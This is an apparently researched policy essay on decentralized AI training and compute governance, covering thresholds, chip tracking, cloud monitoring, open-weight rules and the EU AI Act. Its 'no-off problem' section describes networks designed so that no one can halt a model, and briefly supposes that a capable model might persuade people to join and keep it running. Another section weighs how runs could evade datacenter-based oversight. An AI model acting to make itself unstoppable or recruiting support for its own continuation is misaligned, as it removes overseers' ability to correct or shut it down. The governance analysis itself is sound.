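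In 2024, Ball was unsure whether a training run could be split across datacenters with different owners or different types of chips. Ryabinin's papers had already shown that both were possible for small models. Covenant-72B has since shown that independent participants can train a much larger model together, though nobody has shown this at the scale of a frontier model.

Much of Ball's case against thresholds does not depend on decentralized training. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small developers over time. If lawmakers raise it, they miss smaller models that have caught up with older large ones. Ball says that models with 8 billion parameters, for example, matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months.

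Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own datacenters that can supply enough compute for a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever they install the chips. Cloud companies already record their clients' usage and network traffic, and they could share information to spot a client who splits a training run among them. Large datacenters would also be difficult to build in secret, because they require a lot of money, scarce chips and visible construction.

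The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise treats compute as a good basis for verification because it is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it. This argument is strong for multi-datacenter training but weaker for a network with thousands of small owners, since watching a dozen companies would miss most of them. But large decentralized runs have so far used datacenter GPUs, which also leave purchase or rental records.

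Transformer adds that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips, so developers using it might need neither huge facilities nor new fiber-optic lines, both of which governments can easily spot.

### The No-Off Problem

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan, distinguishes multi-datacenter training from community training. The distinction matters most when a government wants to halt a run. A government can order a company to stop training a model even if the work is spread across twenty sites, but there may be nobody to order if a network has no coordinator.

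Kryś and colleagues cite two pieces of Ryabinin's work, Moshpit SGD for nodes that average their updates directly with each other and Hivemind for networks that reorganize themselves when a machine fails. But they distinguish between a network that needs no central server and one that needs no organization to run it, and note that no training protocol is fully decentralized yet.

Ryabinin's experiments removed the server but still had organizers, such as those who approved sahajBERT's volunteers. More recent runs also had people in charge, and Macrocosmos stopped Orion-100B when it cost too much. These systems show that training can survive the loss of individual machines, but not that it can survive a decision by its organizers to stop.

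Alexander Long of Pluralis named this concern the "no-off problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He proposes networks in which participants earn partial ownership of a model by contributing compute. The model would stay split among them so that nobody could take a complete copy. It would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online to hold all its parts. Stopping it would require nearly everyone to disconnect at about the same time, and each of them would lose income by doing so. A capable model might also persuade new people to join.

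Petals already has part of this property, since its users can route around a server that goes offline. Kryś and colleagues point out that an ordinary open-weight model is easier to restrain than it seems, because running it at scale takes specialized chips, usually in large clusters. A network that spread this work over many independent machines would remove that point of control.

To show that such training is feasible, Long surveys Moshpit SGD, DeDLOC, SWARM, Learning@home and Petals. Long concludes that the remaining obstacles are matters of engineering rather than theory, but also lists five properties that no system had yet combined:

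- It works over ordinary internet connections.
- It splits a model too big for any one node.
- It lets nodes join and leave freely.
- It withstands sabotage.
- It copes with mixed hardware.

Covenant-72B came closer in 2026 by letting strangers join and checking their work, but each participant still needed enough hardware for the whole model.

Long also argues that a paid network could gather far more compute than any company. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. This comparison is misleading because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining machines. By Epoch AI's estimate, the money invested in Bitcoin mining would pay for only about one gigawatt of AI capacity, which is about four times Long's figure for Meta rather than seventy times.

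Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of this approach but argues that decentralization lowers the overall risk from AI. Power would be less concentrated, competitors would have more reason to cooperate, and the public could see the training data and methods. People also couldn't remove a model's safeguards on their own if nobody had a complete copy.

Long has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Pluralis builds such networks. That makes the warning more credible than the reassurance. The claim about safeguards also depends on preventing the model from being copied, and Long doesn't provide a technical design for doing so. The claim doesn't apply to Hivemind because, as Long notes, anyone can take the finished weights from a Hivemind run.

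Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders might be able to stop a dangerous training run by spending money to submit bad updates, if the network checked contributions only occasionally. Better checks would protect honest projects from sabotage but also remove this way of stopping a dangerous one.

### How much datacenter oversight could miss

In its forecast of decentralized training, Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit which models regulation can affect, to the extent that enforcement relies on training happening in large datacenters. If a network can train models up to a certain size elsewhere, a regulator who monitors only large datacenters can't reliably control models below that size.

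As of December 2026, that size is well below both legal thresholds. If the largest decentralized run grew 20-fold a year, the average from 2020 to 2025, it would pass the EU threshold in about a year. At the pace since Consilience, roughly 1.7-fold in a year, it would take almost six years.

Volunteers alone might exceed the EU threshold, but probably not California's. Epoch AI estimates that a network as large as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's, though training would probably run less efficiently than protein simulations. An investment on the scale of Bitcoin mining could pay for a run well above both thresholds, but buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware would leave many records. A paid network of many medium-sized owners may be the hardest to regulate, because it could gather more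 compute than volunteers without any single purchase standing out.

The EU may change its threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), recommends raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would then be about 200 times Covenant-72B's training compute instead of 20, so many more decentralized models would legally escape these duties.

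Enforcement is weak for conventional training too. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Ansari also rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related controls. Governments could already use cloud billing records and physical inspections, while chip registries and know-your-customer checks need some more engineering or coordination. Meters built into chips to count their operations need basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them.

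Decentralized training weakens some of these controls more than others. One proposal is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips so that they can't be combined into a cluster for frontier training. Methods that need less communication directly undermine this proposal, and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names SWARM as one of them. Controls that track the chips still work when the links between them are slow. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls also still matter, because training with less communication doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

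Ansari warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Decentralized runs grew more slowly in 2026, which makes that condition look less likely to hold soon.

### Possible countermeasures

Robi Rahman's study for MIRI, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), evaluates how feasible it would be for developers to evade registration and monitoring through distributed training. It recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

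A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip from the factory onward. It suits oversight of decentralized training because it doesn't depend on where the chips are, and because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023. But a government would also have to trace the many chips already in use, and officials could misuse the commercially sensitive information in the registry.

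Information sharing among cloud providers addresses Ball's objection most directly. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip use and raise a warning as it nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. To catch split runs, the providers would have to combine their totals, including across borders. Kryś and colleagues think such runs are difficult to detect without this cooperation and that work on know-your-customer schemes is moving too slowly.

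Whistleblower programs don't depend on technology. A company with a dozen sites needs many employees who know what it is doing, and some may report a breach. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the ways to uncover undeclared training runs. An open network has even less chance of staying secret, because it has to recruit participants publicly and regulators can join. Deciding who is responsible for such a network's training run will probably be harder than finding it.

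Inspections are the most established option, with decades of precedent in nuclear arms control. They work for companies with a few large facilities, but they take a lot of labor, and no agency could visit thousands of small sites. They would be most useful for checking sites identified through chip records or whistleblowers.

This does not mean regulators should treat distributed training as suspicious in itself. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) recommends it as a way for Europe to train frontier models by combining its computing sites. Regulators can more easily supervise a developer that declares a run of this size than one that hides a smaller run.

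California will soon have a chance to address some of these gaps. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, and it could propose a rule for compute that many participants supply together.

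## What does this research mean for policy on open models?

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The strongest such models have so far come from companies that paid for the training and then chose to give the result away. Ryabinin and various co-authors wanted researchers to depend less on those companies' choices.

### What Ryabinin and co-authors wanted

In the DeDLOC paper, Diskin and colleagues complain that expensive clusters make some research "the exclusive domain" of a few large companies and even fewer universities. Public collections of trained models help, but mostly with the languages and tasks that interested the models' creators. Many researchers therefore work on problems for which a model exists "rather than the problems that most need solving." The Bengali model was an attempt to fill one of these gaps.

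Ryabinin and Gusev hoped that volunteers' computers would let researchers train models at a scale that only large corporations could afford. They suggested that participants might get access to a finished system based on how much they had contributed, or that a web service might accept computing power instead of showing ads or charging a subscription, so they didn't assume that everyone would get the results for free.

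In the Petals ethics statement, Borzunov and colleagues foresaw no direct harm except that more of the public could use models trained on unfiltered web text. They added that all the models they served were already public. This is a fair point about BLOOM, but they built Petals because most researchers couldn't afford the hardware to run such models. Lowering that cost lets more people use a model, even if its weights were already public.

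Ryabinin also contributed to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, which came out of a 2024 meeting organized by Mozilla and the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. In it, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) argue that a handful of companies shouldn't have outsized control over language models, and propose a legal "safe harbor" that would give organizations time to correct licensing errors in their datasets. But this is a group statement about data, and Ryabinin is in the third of three tiers of authors.

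Ryabinin's website describes an interest in making advances in deep learning "more efficient and broadly accessible." Someone can want that and still support compute thresholds or limits on releasing weights. Ryabinin has made no known public statement on either, though talks or interviews may contain one.

Gensyn, a startup that builds decentralized training systems, has used Ryabinin's words in a broader argument. Its essay *GPT@home* asks whether one or two companies should control all the leading AI systems, then quotes "Together's Max Ryabinin" on the cost of hardware. The quoted passage comes from the 2020 paper with Gusev and is about who can afford to do research.

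### Could pooled training replace the companies that release models?

Long argued in December 2024 that companies can't keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. A company that is behind may release its early models to attract developers, but it eventually has to earn the money back. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls releasing a model that cost billions "financial suicide". If they are right, companies could stop releasing open models, and pooled training would be one way to keep producing them.

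The prediction has no date, which makes it hard to test. The month after Long's paper appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time. Companies evidently have reasons to release expensive models, though they could stop doing so.

If they did, pooled training could replace only part of what they provide now. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to produce larger open models, provided they keep releasing their weights. It expects these models to trail the frontier, though better algorithms and hardware should keep them from falling too far behind. So far, the most capable pooled models have been much weaker than the best free ones. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained with a similar amount of compute and released around the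 same time.

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters per token and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about seven times as much as Covenant-72B. This suggests that models from pooled training could replace the open-weight models of 2023, but not yet those of 2024.

Pooling also doesn't make the training free. If a company can't afford to give a model away, a hundred GPU owners who expect to be paid probably can't either. Volunteers can, and the case for pooled training is strongest where people have a reason to volunteer. SahajBERT was tiny, but Bengali speakers wanted it, and no company had to be persuaded that it would be profitable.

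A new supply of open models could be a problem for regulators. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralized projects could help spread powerful capabilities, especially if the companies that now release weights stop doing so. They also note that post-training, which improves an existing model, is particularly well suited to decentralized networks. The early evidence is mixed. One benchmark study found that INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues note that decentralization may not have been the cause.

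They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall. They recommend judging it by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models. By that standard, a pooled model adds little risk if it is weaker than one people can already download for free. The risk would grow if companies stopped releasing their models openly, which is also when pooled training would be most useful to researchers. A government that wanted to restrict pooled training at that point would have to decide whether to accept that open models might stop improving.

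### Does running an open model still take a datacenter?

Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model for many users still takes large clusters, which governments can regulate. Petals is a partial counterexample because it ran BLOOM on personal and university servers.

But it generated less than one token per second with that model. Long cites a later figure of up to 6 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters. That is fast enough for a chat, but at that speed a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would take almost half an hour.

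Petals is also an inefficient way to serve many people. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 12 servers with slow connections and had eight users generate text at once. Each user's speed dropped by about 20%, to a combined total of roughly 3.6 tokens per second. A conventional server with eight A100 GPUs produced 29 tokens per second when handling eight requests at once. The simulated servers shared three A100s, so the conventional server produced about three times as many tokens per GPU. Petals also lets people use the network without contributing a server, so demand can outgrow supply. Borzunov and colleagues suggested rewarding contributors with points to spend on faster service.

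Petals hardly weakens the argument that regulators can rely on datacenters when the concern is mass use of a model. It weakens the argument more when the concern is a small group that needs only one copy and can tolerate slow answers. Someone avoiding a regulator would be poorly hidden on the public network, since some servers can recover the user's text, but could use a private Petals network instead.

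Newer software may make small-scale use easier. In *Import AI 409* (April 2025), Clark describes Prima.cpp, which splits a model among the devices in a home. Its developers ran 70-billion-parameter models on two laptops, a desktop and a phone, 15 times faster than with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Clark points out that decentralization needs both open weights and software like this to run them.

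Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, address the delay that slows Petals. Their system produces an entire sequence, instead of a single token, in one pass through the servers. In their largest test, they measured serving speed at 75.8 billion parameters on three machines with datacenter GPUs, connected over the public internet. The method requires a model designed for it, so it wouldn't speed up existing open-weight models.

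### Would it spread power more widely?

Clark claims in the same newsletter that decentralized training "will alter the political economy of superintelligence." Much AI policy assumes that only a few organizations can gather enough compute to build powerful systems. Clark argues that loose federations could join those few organizations if models trained on pooled compute turn out to be good and make money. He predicted a decentralized training run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was under way by then.

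So far, though, these federations have been small and well equipped. Covenant-72B averaged 17 participants per round, each with a server full of datacenter GPUs. That is a wider group than one company, but it isn't the general public, and the model they trained was far behind the frontier.

Long argues for spreading power out of concern about a few models becoming part of daily life. For example, if schools everywhere use AI tutors built on the same handful of models, the companies behind them will influence how students think about contested questions. Smaller countries would have to accept models designed elsewhere, but with pooled training they could contribute compute to a shared model and get a say in its design. Kryś and colleagues also think that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power.

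Decentralized training research meant to help outsiders may help the leading companies at least as much. Large companies can adopt any technique that makes decentralized training work better, and they have far more chips to use it with. Training across distant sites also helps them get around local shortages of electricity.

Long's own proposal has a related weakness. Participants would own a share of the model in proportion to the compute they contribute, and Long notes that large centralized clusters could take part. A big cloud company could therefore join and acquire much of the model. Long accepts that participants with more compute would have more influence, but expects power to be less concentrated than it is today. That outcome would depend on the network's rules, such as a cap on any one member's votes, which Long doesn't specify.

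### Models that many people train and nobody can download

A model trained by a community won't necessarily be open, though people often assume it will. Long proposes a closed one, called a Protocol Model, that would stay split among its participants. Using it would require credentials, which the network would give out in return for compute and which holders could sell. Extracting a working copy would have to take more compute than training the model from scratch.

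The reason is that if anyone could take the finished weights, somebody would run them in a datacenter more cheaply than the network could. The credentials would then lose their value, and nobody would have had a reason to pay for the training. Long sees the same problem with companies' free releases, and on The Index Podcast connects it to control, arguing that people who can't create a model have no way to enforce ownership of it.

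| Model | Who supplies the compute | Can anyone download it? | Who could a regulator contact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | Meta | Yes | Meta |
| sahajBERT | Volunteers and the research team | Yes | The organizers |
| Protocol Model (proposed) | Participants who earn a share | No | Possibly nobody |

For most users, a Protocol Model would be like a commercial model on a company's website. They couldn't inspect the weights or adapt the model without the network's consent. That would help protect its safeguards, but researchers would lose much of what makes open weights useful to them. Governments would face a closed model without a company behind it. Policies that treat all decentralized models as open would misclassify it.

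### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models depends on how a provider releases a model, not on how many people trained it. Providers of open-source general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, providers must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

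A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption, even if it is fully open. Its provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even when its training compute is below the threshold.

Covenant-72B is far below that line, so an open release could qualify. A Protocol Model of any size could not qualify, because its weights would never be public. The full legal duties for a commercial model would therefore apply, but the design might leave nobody to carry them out.

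Even the lighter duties could be difficult for a collective to meet. In the Teutonic contest, participants trained on whatever data they liked, so the organizers may not know enough about the data to summarize it. Baack and colleagues note that developers often cite the threat of copyright lawsuits as a reason to reveal less about their data. Volunteers without lawyers have even more reason to withhold this information.

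Baack and colleagues also observe that many open-source projects have no legal entity responsible for what they produce. This is a problem for contributors as well as regulators, because a legal entity can limit contributors' personal liability. The organizers of sahajBERT could have set one up, since it was clear who was in charge.

A regulator could start with whoever published the finished file of an open-weight model, even if the network that trained it had no organizers. A Protocol Model has no finished file to publish, so if a government wants someone to be responsible for it, the practical time to require a legal entity is before training starts, while the project still needs founders to write the software and recruit participants.
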